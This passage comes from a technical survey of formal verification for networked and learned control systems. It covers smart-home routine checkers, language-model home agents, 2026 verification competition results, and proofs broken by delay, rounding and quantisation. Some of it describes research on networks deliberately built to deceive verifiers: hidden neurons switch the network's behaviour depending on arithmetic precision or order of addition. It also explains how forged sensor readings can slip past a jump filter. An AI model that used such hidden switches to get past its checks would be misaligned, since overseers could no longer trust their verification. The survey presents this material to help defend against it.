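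Knox tracks only how many commands each routine has finished. For the seven routines, this gives 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, combinations. For each one, Knox computes how the routines have set every condition in a safety rule. If routines have set a condition to different values, or none has set it, Knox uses whichever value is worse for the rule. No real order can produce a worse result, so a rule that passes in every combination holds in every order.

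One rule requires a porch light or a floodlight to be on whenever the outdoor camera is on. One routine turns on the camera and the porch light at 8 pm, another turns off the porch light at 1 am, and a third turns off the floodlight after ten minutes without motion. The first two routines set the porch light to different states, so Knox treats it as off once all three have finished. The floodlight is also off, so Knox reports a violation, which can actually occur at 1 am.

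Knox checked 500 routines in 0.24 seconds, while an earlier tool, TapChecker, took 69 seconds. TapChecker compares routines in pairs. Even after Menezes and colleagues extended it to compare groups of three, it missed up to 12.2% of the violations in one test, while Knox missed none.

Fewer than 4% of Knox's reports were false alarms, but Menezes and colleagues could measure this only for up to three routines with three commands each. The rate was about 1% for two routines with two commands each, so it may be higher in a real home with more routines. The figure also leaves out false alarms caused by Knox's model, which assumes that any routine can start at any time and that routines contain no conditions. Knox would therefore reject the locking rule in the smoke example even after the repair. The model also assumes that the hub and devices never fail.

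### Homes and factories run by language models

Researchers are now giving language models control of networked devices. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) trains and tests models on the hardest tasks in HomeBench, a set of smart-home instructions. These tasks mix valid and invalid instructions for several devices, and the best model in the benchmark's original tests got only 38% right. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also used another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to generate 50 tests of how a model responds to failures, including a split network and an update that has to be undone, and they checked each test by hand. In *From Ideal to Real* (2026), a language model instead plays the resident of a simulated home while a tester looks for unsafe states. Because both papers rely on testing, their results don't prove anything about untested cases.

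Language models are far too large for the network verifiers described earlier, so most checking happens between the model and the devices. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) checks that the room in each command exists, that the device is in that room and that it has the requested function. These checks catch invented devices, but they don't catch unsafe commands to real ones, such as an order to unlock the front door at 3 am.

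Lost replies are a harder problem. If a lock's confirmation gets lost, the hub can safely send "unlock" again, but resending a command to a drug pump could give the patient a second dose. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Huawei, gives each device function a contract that states when an agent may use it, what it should achieve, what evidence shows that it worked, and what the agent may do after an interruption. A missing reply counts as an unknown outcome, not as a failure. The agent may then look for more evidence or stop, but it may repeat the action only if evidence shows that the first attempt failed and the contract allows another.

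In simulated tests, ADF-EA completed all 14 tasks that were meant to succeed, without sending a forbidden command. Across five agent frameworks, it blocked all 50 calls to unavailable devices. Li and colleagues prove that the system declares a task complete or permits a recovery step only when its rules allow it. The proofs assume that the contracts and sensor interfaces are correct and that every command passes through the system.

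*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee because the language model's plan is a fixed list of rules. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes a lower and an upper bound on the worst case for each requirement. The system accepts the plan only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement in every case, and it repeats the check when conditions change. The paper's test problems include Pac-Man and grid worlds, which are much simpler than a home.

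Factories offer a similar opportunity because model checkers already exist for the programs on programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that control factory machines. In *SemaPLC* (2026), language-model agents write these programs, and the code must pass verification. *PLCWorld* (2026) tests generated programs in a simulated plant. An agent that writes a program in advance is easier to check than one that sends commands live, because the program is fixed before checking starts.

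*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes *ProbGuard* (2025), a method that warns when an agent acting live is likely to reach an unsafe state. The method learns a probabilistic model from recorded runs. Its warnings have statistical guarantees, but these depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones.

### Learned planners under a model checker

Some IoT systems reconfigure themselves when traffic or energy supplies change. In *Quantitative Verification-Aided Machine Learning*, Cámara, Muccini and Vaidhyanathan use a learned component to propose changes and a probabilistic model checker to test whether they are feasible. The checker blocks infeasible proposals, so the learned component's mistakes waste time but do not get past it. The learned component uses the checker's results to improve. Muccini (2020) reports that the combination made better decisions than either method alone.

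In other designs, the learned component runs first and selects what the model checker examines. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) studies a wireless sensor network with 4,096 possible configurations. Simulating each one thousands of times would take too long, so a linear formula fitted to earlier results predicts the packet loss of every configuration. Statistical model checking then examines only the most promising ones. If a wrong prediction excludes the best configuration, it is never checked.

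Over 200 rounds, the first 30 for training, the chosen configuration's packet loss was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than the best one's, and at worst 10.4 points higher. Gheibi and colleagues also derive a limit on this error, but it is very loose. With 30 rounds of 4,096 training examples and packet loss anywhere from 0 to 100%, their formula gives a limit of more than 30 percentage points, with at most 81% confidence. The formula also assumes that the training examples are independent, which is doubtful for successive rounds in one network.

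### Forged readings and learned intrusion detectors

A model checker treats a forged reading as one more possible event, as IoTSan does, while a reachability proof treats it as a disturbance. In the loop used earlier, the controller corrects half of the measured deviation, and failure means |x| ≥ 1. The loop stays safe forever if the error e in the reading always satisfies |e| < 1. An attacker who can make e equal to 10 causes a failure in one step, so the proof is useful only if something limits e.

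A second, independent sensor protects against forged readings better than a filter that rejects sudden jumps, because an attacker can get past the filter by shifting the readings a little at a time. Suppose the second sensor is accurate to within 0.1 and the controller stops whenever the two sensors differ by more than 0.8. A forged reading that gets through is then wrong by at most 0.9, which the control loop tolerates. The proof assumes that the attacker controls only one sensor. That attacker can still stop the machine at any time by sending a wildly wrong value.

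Many systems use a learned anomaly or intrusion detector instead of a second sensor. The proof then needs the detector to flag every forged reading with an error of 1 or more. A neural-network verifier can establish this for a stated range of inputs, such as all small variations on a recorded attack, but an attacker can use inputs outside that range. A high detection rate in tests does not guarantee that the detector will flag those inputs, because the tests contain only known attacks. False alarms are also a problem, since a detector that checks ten messages a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand raises 864 false alarms a day, too many for the system to stop at each one.

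### Platoons and fleets

Vehicles in a platoon follow one another closely and often share their speeds by radio. With contracts, engineers can verify the platoon one car at a time. The proof for each car assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than a set limit, and shows that the car itself stays within the same limit. If every car satisfies this contract, the argument covers a platoon of any length.

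The guarantee may be hard to meet because each follower reacts later than the car ahead and may have to brake harder to keep its distance. In the cruise control problem, the lead car brakes with a command of −2. If each car brakes 10% harder than the one ahead, the tenth follower needs a command of about −5.2, which is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the lead car's. Engineers call a platoon string stable if disturbances shrink from car to car. Radio helps because every car can learn of the braking at once, but the proof then depends on messages arriving on time.

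When all the vehicles in a fleet run the same learned controller, they share its faults. If one vehicle handles a situation badly, the others will too, so calculations that treat their failures as independent are too optimistic.

### What a remote update does to a proof

A proof about a neural network applies to only one set of weights, which a remote update can replace. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, notes that standards for critical systems require manufacturers to establish a product's trustworthiness at design time and forbid later changes. Aircraft makers even stockpile the microprocessors they will need for decades of production. Tesla, by contrast, was already sending its cars new software about once a month.

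When a neural network is retrained, how much of a proof stays valid depends on how the proof used the old network. The repaired smoke rule works with any presence detector, so retraining the detector doesn't affect its proof. In the crosswind and drug-dosing proofs, only the condition on the neural network needs to be checked again, and the part in the theorem prover stays valid. Reachability proofs must be redone. That takes seconds for cruise control, but the original VerticalCAS analysis took 175 hours of processor time.

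Comparing the old and new networks can save some of this work. If the original proof tolerated an error of δ in every command, it is enough to show that

|f_new(x) − f_old(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the range the proof covers

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this query. The same check would apply to a network compressed for a small chip. *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach* (2025) addresses the problem for factory controllers. Containment means that every behaviour of the new program was already possible in the old one, so a safety proof about the old program carries over.

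Updates rarely reach all devices at once. While 20 devices are switching over, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of old and new versions. With contracts, each version needs to be checked only once, against the same contract. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* argues that critical self-adaptive software should be verified continually as its surroundings change.

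### Learning, physics and networking together

Most of the work described here covers two of these three aspects. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines learning and physics but does not model a communication network. It analyzes ordinary control code together with a neural network that models the plant and has a known error limit. A program with k branches that runs for H periods has k^H possible paths, so four branches and 20 periods give 1.1 trillion paths, as many as the combined states of 20 four-state devices. RampoNN computes bounds for whole groups of paths, discards the groups it can prove safe and searches the rest for violations. This made finding violations up to 98% faster on a water tank and a car engine.

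| Work | Learned part | Physical process | Unreliable messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control proofs, 2026 | Controller | Equations of motion | None |
| RampoNN | Model of the plant | Learned, with an error limit | None |
| IoTSan | None | Events such as "smoke" | Failed devices and links |
| Gheibi and colleagues | Predictor of packet loss | None | Simulated packet loss |
| ADF-EA | Language-model agent | Simulated, outside the proofs | Missing and uncertain replies |

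None of the five proves a property of all three together. ADF-EA includes all three in its tests, but its proofs cover the permission rules and not how a device moves.

A combined proof for cruise control would have to account for which readings arrive. Over 50 control periods, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, patterns of lost and received messages. Treating a missing reading as an error in the last one received avoids having to check each pattern. If the link never loses more than two readings in a row, the newest reading is at most 0.2 seconds old, apart from transmission delay. At a closing speed of 7 metres per second, the gap it reports is wrong by at most 1.4 metres, and a reachability tool can include that error as a disturbance. The proof would then depend on the link never losing more than two readings in a row. But according to Sifakis, most protocols in large-scale systems are not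 predictable in time and cannot guarantee reasonably short response times.

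## How large a system can be verified, and what stops larger ones?

In 2026, four tools proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In that year's closed-loop competition, no controller had more than a thousand neurons, yet all the tools that tried one particular problem failed to solve it. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to what a tool can verify. The number of separate cases the tool has to consider matters more, and it can grow exponentially.

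### What the theory rules out

The *Reluplex* paper proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is hard because 3-SAT, a version of Boolean satisfiability (SAT), can be translated into it. SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and all of them must hold. No known method is fast on every such formula.

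A ReLU network can encode any of these formulas. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, one neuron computes ReLU(q − p − r), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is

y₁ = 1 − (the sum of these neurons over all clauses)

so y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause holds. The network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, where they have no logical meaning. Two more neurons per variable detect this, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these terms. The property to verify is that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. It holds exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every SAT problem.

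This result concerns the worst case. One benchmark in the 2026 network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has 100 random formulas encoded as networks. The largest formulas have 100 variables, and so about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools answered all 100 correctly, with a limit of about 100 seconds per formula. A single bound or contradiction can rule out a huge number of combinations at once.

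For closed loops, there is a stronger negative result. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 proof that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. This means no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether it reaches a given state. The usual proof uses a hybrid system to simulate a computer. A physical quantity with the value 2⁻ⁿ stores the number n, halving the quantity adds one to n, doubling it subtracts one, and the switching rules act as the program. The system reaches a certain state exactly when the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

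Undecidability does not rule out a sound tool that sometimes answers "unknown". The undecidability argument also assumes perfect precision and unlimited time. Any fixed disturbance would wipe out the stored number once n was large enough, and the argument does not apply to a cruise control problem with only 50 control periods.

The growing number of cases causes more trouble in practice. Cutting each of six ranges into eight parts gives 262,144 boxes, and each further range multiplies that number by eight.

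### The 2026 network competition

In VNN-COMP 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,618 queries about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations, and received full points on all 245 queries in the extended track. Vibecheck solved 92% of the main-track queries, and PyRAT, which came third, solved 79%.

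Nearly a third of the main-track queries come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, on which the top two tools solved every query. Without that benchmark, the share of queries that α,β-CROWN solved falls to 91%.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months. It combines known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that may be new. It received no penalties for wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN received one. This is good evidence that Vibecheck is sound, but it is not proof. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. One benchmark tests for false proofs by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Vibecheck found 39 of them and gave no wrong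 answers there.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Number of inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
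| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The shares are not directly comparable, because time limits differ and some designers removed queries that a simple method could already prove (for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers).

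The tools returned 36 answers for the traffic sign classifiers, and all were refutations. Many values inside these networks can only be −1 or +1, so a tiny change in the image can flip a neuron whose sum is close to zero from one to the other.

### Why a huge network can be easier than a small one

The number of parameters determines how long one pass through the network takes. The number of passes depends mostly on how many neurons are undecided, which depends on how much the input can vary.

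Suppose a neuron's sum is 2 for the original image. If one input with weight 0.5 can change by up to 1, the sum stays between 1.5 and 2.5, so the neuron is always active. If 100 inputs with that weight can each change by up to 0.1, the sum can be anywhere from −3 to 7, so the neuron could be active or inactive.

The VGG16 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. When only a few pixels change, most neurons keep their state, so the network is almost linear over the set of inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 queries in under 30 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each, presumably because they allow many more pixels to change. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but they are easy to verify for a similar reason, because they have only two inputs. Five tools solved all 32 lattice queries.

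The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, but every query lets all 3,072 pixel values change by up to 1/255. Their attention layers also multiply quantities that both depend on the image, and products are harder to bound than ReLUs. If a and b each range over [−1, 1], the tightest linear bounds on ab allow anything from −1 to 1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. For a ReLU over the same range, the triangle relaxation allows only 0 to 0.5 at z = 0. Splitting the ReLU's range at 0 makes its bounds exact in both halves. Halving the ranges of a and b gives four cases, each with a quarter of the error, but no number of splits makes the bounds on the product exact. Attention then applies the softmax function, which adds exponentials and a division.

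The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, taking a little over a second on each. This result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network computes it. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x but contains two undecided neurons. The program Relusplitter rewrites existing networks in this way without changing their outputs. On 120 queries from its benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, PyRAT solved 94 and NNV solved 57.

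### Networks trained for verification can still be too hard

Certified training uses a verifier's bounds during training, much like the method described earlier for Lyapunov functions. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. The benchmark's developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out without an answer, and these alone used about 35 days of computing time.

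| Images and allowed change | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

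The timeouts can make it unclear which network is more robust. The true share of robust images lies between 66.0% and 72.6% in the first row and between 60.3% and 74.6% in the second, depending on how many of the unfinished checks would succeed. The wide network may be more robust, even though the tool proved a smaller share of its images robust.

The competition used 60 of these checks, 18 of which had timed out in the original test. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck solved 33.

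### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP 2026 had 12 benchmarks and four tools. Sasaki and colleagues describe the controllers as fairly simple, with at most five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs. The table shows how three of the tools did on the harder problems. "Pieces" are the parts a tool divided the starting set into.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
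| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Unknown | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s, 640 pieces | Not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 s | 22 s, 25 pieces | 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 227 s, smaller starting set | Unknown | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

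No tool was best on every problem. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which can start anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, and it must climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CORA, which tracks curved relationships between variables, proved this with little difficulty. CROWN-Reach had to split each of the three position ranges into eight parts and one velocity range into two, which gives the 1,024 pieces.

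JuliaReach was not precise enough to verify the full problem, but it found a proof in about 10 seconds when every starting range was a hundredth as wide. Covering the original starting set would take 100⁶ (one trillion) pieces of that size. At 10 seconds each, the proof would take about 300,000 years on one machine.

The pole on a cart is hard to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 control periods. If the computed set of possible states grew by an unnecessary 5% in each period, it would be about 11 times too wide after 50 periods and about 40 billion times too wide after 500. A network checked on its own needs only one pass, so errors don't accumulate in this way. CORA's proof covers a starting set with each range reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

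Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying spacecraft docking to the curved speed limit, since the plant and controller are comparatively simple. The small margin below the limit at some starting points may also make verification difficult. The craft can start as close as 99 metres from its target, where the limit is 0.403 metres per second, at a speed of up to 0.396, so even a small over-approximation can cross the limit. JuliaReach could verify the system with the velocity range halved, which increases the smallest initial margin from less than 0.01 to about 0.2 metres per second.

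The verdicts hardly changed from 2025, when the competition used the same 12 problems on the same hardware. JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote part of it. One double pendulum proof took 14 minutes instead of 40, but JuliaReach still could not prove the quadrotor or docking properties.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

The navigation problem has two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Both have the same structure, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained the first on individual states. They trained the second on sets of states that represent uncertainty about the true state, and adjusted its weights using the outputs for each whole set. This discourages very different outputs for similar states, so the sets computed during verification stay smaller. CORA verified the second controller 180 times faster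 than the first, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

Such training does not guarantee safety. The "more robust" controller in the double pendulum benchmark violates its specification. That specification has tighter limits than the one for the "less robust" controller, so the results don't show which controller is better.

The navigation results compare how easy the controllers are to verify but not how well they drive, so the loss in performance is unknown. For image classifiers, the loss can be large. The certified networks in the table above classify about 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 and about 84% when trained to tolerate changes of 2/255, while ordinary training reaches well over 90%.

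### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, a common response is to retrain the controller, but this can introduce new failures elsewhere. Blocking any action that leads directly to an unsafe state often comes too late. For example, a fast car close to an obstacle can no longer stop. In such cases, the repair must change the controller's earlier actions.

Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, a method that searches backwards for that earlier decision. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each cell:

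1. Compute the reachable sets forward until an action leads to an unsafe state or one from which failure is known to be unavoidable.
2. Look for a different action that keeps the system safe from there.
3. If there is none, go back one control period and look for an action with a safe continuation that is one period longer. Repeat this as often as necessary.
4. Combine the changes needed for all the failures. If two of them require different actions in the same cell, continue the search.
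5. Change the affected cells and resume the forward analysis from the earliest period that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. The certificate covers a fixed number of control periods, or unlimited time if the reachable set stops growing. If the search tries every available action, it finds a repair whenever one exists within the over-approximation of the plant. Otherwise it returns "unknown", even if the real system has a safe repair that the computed sets are too loose to show. Trying every action is slow because, with five actions and ten periods, a single chain of decisions already has almost 10 million possibilities.

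The method repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a driving task. These controllers were logic circuits built from small lookup tables, which can be trained by gradient descent like a neural network. A repair changes only the chosen cells, so the controller behaves as before in all other states.

An existing neural network would first have to be replaced by a controller of this kind, which rounds its inputs and outputs to a limited set of values. According to Kresse and colleagues, even coarse rounding often reduced performance only slightly in earlier experiments on standard control tasks, including control of a simulated humanoid robot. The repair can also make the controller less efficient, for example by making a car brake earlier.

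### Smaller networks and faster hardware

A smaller network usually has fewer undecided neurons. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, using the standard network instead of the wide one lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points but cuts timeouts by more than half. With changes of 8/255, accuracy and timeouts are almost the same for both networks.

Shrinking a network to make it verifiable sacrifices more accuracy when the task needs a complicated network. The transformer benchmark uses networks with sharply reduced numbers of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training them to resist small input changes probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy. In the emergency-braking proofs described earlier, replacing the attention network with a smaller one also made the distance estimates less accurate.

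Running verification on GPUs does not change the controller, so it does not reduce the controller's performance. VNN-COMP entrants could choose between machines of equal cost with and without a GPU, and the eight highest-ranked tools all ran on machines with one. But faster hardware cannot keep up with the exponential growth in the number of cases to check. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more levels of splitting, because each level doubles the number of cases and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For the quadrotor, it could divide each of the six starting ranges only about three times more finely.

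Better algorithms can help more by removing cases. The developers of α,β-CROWN told Kaulen and colleagues that a new method for discarding parts of the problem cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half. But if each extra level of splitting doubles the work, halving the running time allows only one more level.

Running a verifier on a GPU can also weaken its guarantee. PyRAT's developers promise protection against rounding errors only when the tool runs on a CPU, but PyRAT needs a GPU to verify large networks quickly.

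## Does a proof about the model hold for the device that runs it?

A verifier analyses a network file and some equations. On the device that runs the network, commands arrive late, the processor rounds every number, and an engineer may have compressed the network to fit a small chip. Any one of these differences can mean that the proof doesn't hold for the device. The verifier's result may also be wrong for the model itself.

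### When a command takes effect

In the single-pendulum problem mentioned earlier, timing alone determines whether the requirement holds. The rod starts up to 1.175 radians from upright and may still be falling outwards. The requirement is that it stay between 0 and 1 radian from upright from 0.5 to 1 second. Sasaki and colleagues report proofs for a network that holds each command for 0.05 seconds and a refutation for one that reacts continuously.

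A faster reaction can do worse even in a one-line control loop. Suppose the controller sets the rate of change of x to −2x, and x starts at 1 and must be at most 0.35 after half a second. With continuous feedback, x is then e⁻¹, or about 0.37, which is too high. If the controller holds each command for 0.1 seconds, every period multiplies x by 0.8, and after five periods x is about 0.33, which meets the requirement. The held command was computed when x was larger, so it pushes harder than one based on the current x would. The pendulum probably benefits in the same way, because a controller that holds its command eases off slightly later as the rod swings back.

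If the controller in this loop holds each command for a full second, x alternates between 1 and −1 forever. If it holds each command for longer, x grows without limit.

Real hardware also adds delay, because reading the sensor, running the network and sending the command all take time. The delay varies with whatever else the processor is doing, and engineers call this variation jitter. The competition's problems fix the timing in advance, and only the pole-on-a-cart problem specifies a latency, a constant 0.02 seconds.

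Delay can undo a proof for unlimited time. The loop x⁺ = 0.5x + w, from the discussion of invariant sets, stays within ±1 forever if the disturbance w is at most 0.4 in size. Suppose the controller achieves this by subtracting half of the measured state, and its command now arrives one period late:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.5xₖ₋₁ + wₖ

Let the system start at rest, and let the disturbance be −0.4 for three steps and then +0.4 for three steps. The states are

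0, −0.4, −0.8, −1.0, −0.2, 0.7, 1.2

and the last one is unsafe. With punctual commands, no disturbance of the allowed size could have pushed the system from rest beyond 0.8.

An engineer can include a constant delay by adding the previous command to the model as another state variable. For jitter, the verifier must allow the new command to take effect at any time within a stated range, which makes the computed sets larger. Alternatively, the device can hold back every command until the end of the period, which makes the delay constant. Both solutions need a limit on how long the chip takes to run the network. That limit is easier to find for a neural network than for most programs, because a typical controller network does the same number of multiplications for every input.

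### How rounding can invalidate a proof

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers. Processors usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in the common 32-bit format), and round the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The exact answer is 1, but 32-bit arithmetic done from left to right gives 0, because the next 32-bit number above 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2.

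This is enough to make a proved margin disappear. Let a neuron compute

y = 2²⁴ + x − 2²⁴

for x between 0.5 and 1, and require y ≥ 0.4. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so the property holds with a margin of at least 0.1. The 32-bit processor rounds 2²⁴ + x to 2²⁴ and returns 0, so it violates the requirement for every allowed input. A processor that does the subtraction first returns x and satisfies it.

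Ordinary networks have no weights this large, and their rounding errors are tiny. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that even tiny errors can invalidate a robustness proof. They applied MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to image classifiers trained to be robust. They dimmed an image until it only just passed verification, took the worst variation that the property allowed, and changed its pixels by about two ten-millionths. Rounding errors then made the classifier give a wrong answer that the verifier had ruled out. Different implementations of the same layer round differently, so Jia and Rinard searched for such images separately for each one.

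These images lie at the edge of what the verifier accepts. A proof with a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error would have excluded them, but setting that margin requires calculating the error. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc adjustments to a verifier do not solve the problem.

Szász and colleagues considered a supplier who designs a network to deceive the verifier. They gave a digit classifier extra neurons whose sums depend on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of addition, and used these neurons to switch the network's behaviour. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another scored 0.11% when a GPU processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten, because the group size affects the order of addition.

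They then tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN. None reliably detected the precision-dependent switch or the best hidden of the three order-dependent switches. That order-dependent switch did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but a sound verifier for the deployed network would still have to allow for it.

### What outward rounding guarantees

As a standard protection, the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, this puts 2²⁴ + x between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and therefore y between 0 and 2. This range contains both the exact value and the 0 that the processor returns. The verifier then returns "unknown" because it can no longer prove y ≥ 0.4.

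This works here because the tool adds in the same order as the processor. If the tool does the subtraction first, it computes a range of 0.5 to 1 and reports the property as proved, although the processor still returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, the tool's range contains the device's result if the tool follows the device's order, precision and rounding. They also prove that if the order is unknown or varies from run to run, as it often does on parallel hardware, the range misses a possible result for some inputs. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

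A cruder method covers every order at once. By a standard result, adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic gives an error of at most about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their sizes)

whatever the order. For 1,000 numbers of size 1 the limit is 0.06, and a verifier can widen each neuron's range by that much. For the neuron with 2²⁴ in it, the limit is about 4, so the tool would answer "unknown". Actual errors mostly cancel and are far smaller, so this method fails to prove many properties that do hold on the device. Some fast methods for convolutions also do more than reorder a sum, and they need an analysis of their own.

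Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common network file formats hide most implementation details, including number types and numerical optimisations. The paper tests whether general-purpose software verifiers can verify neural network code, including its rounding. Earlier attempts to use such tools on neural networks had mixed results.

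### Networks compressed to 8 bits or fewer

To save memory and energy, engineers often replace each 32-bit weight with a small whole number multiplied by a shared scale. This is called quantisation, and it changes a network much more than floating-point rounding does.

Suppose a car must brake whenever y > 0, and a network computes

y = 0.34a + 0.34b − 0.66c

in a situation where a and b are between 1 and 2 and c is between 0 and 1. The lowest value of y is at a = b = c = 1.

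| Version | Weights | Lowest y |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.34, 0.34, −0.66 | 0.02 |
| 8-bit weights, in steps of 1/127 | 43/127, 43/127, −84/127 | 2/127, or about 0.016 |
| 4-bit weights, in steps of 1/7 | 2/7, 2/7, −5/7 | −1/7, or about −0.14 |

A proof that the trained network always brakes here does not apply to the 4-bit version, which does not brake at that corner. The 8-bit version keeps most of the margin, but only because this neuron has three inputs. Rounding to 8 bits can change each weight by 0.004, and with 1,000 inputs of size 1, those changes could add up to almost 4. A quantised network usually also rounds the values passed between its layers.

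A proof about the trained network can still be useful if a verifier also proves that the outputs of the trained and deployed networks never differ by more than the proof allows, as with remote updates. Tools can answer such queries for small networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries in a new benchmark for comparing ACAS Xu networks of identical structure, proving 46 and refuting 4. For a quantised network, the query would also have to include every rounding step.

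Binary networks restrict weights, and usually the values between layers, to −1 and +1. The largest of the three traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition has 1,772,896 binary weights, which take up 222 kilobytes instead of 7.1 megabytes. It recognises 96.45% of German traffic signs. For each classifier, the benchmark's designers picked three images and allowed every pixel value to change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. This gave the 45 properties mentioned earlier, of which the tools refuted 36 and proved none.

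One image can refute a property, but proving it requires bounds, and the usual bounds are loose for networks with binary neurons. For a ReLU whose input is between −0.01 and 0.01, the triangle relaxation allows an error of at most 0.005. A binary neuron jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so any two straight lines that enclose its output are at least 2 apart at zero, however narrow the input range. The verifier can remove this gap only by splitting the neuron into two cases.

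Binary networks also have an advantage because they add whole numbers, so their sums need no rounding and are the same in any order. But two of the three traffic-sign classifiers have some non-binary parameters in their normalisation layers, where a rounding error can flip the output of a neuron whose sum is close to zero. The third has only binary parameters, and it recognises just 81.54% of the German signs.

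### Exact verification of integer networks

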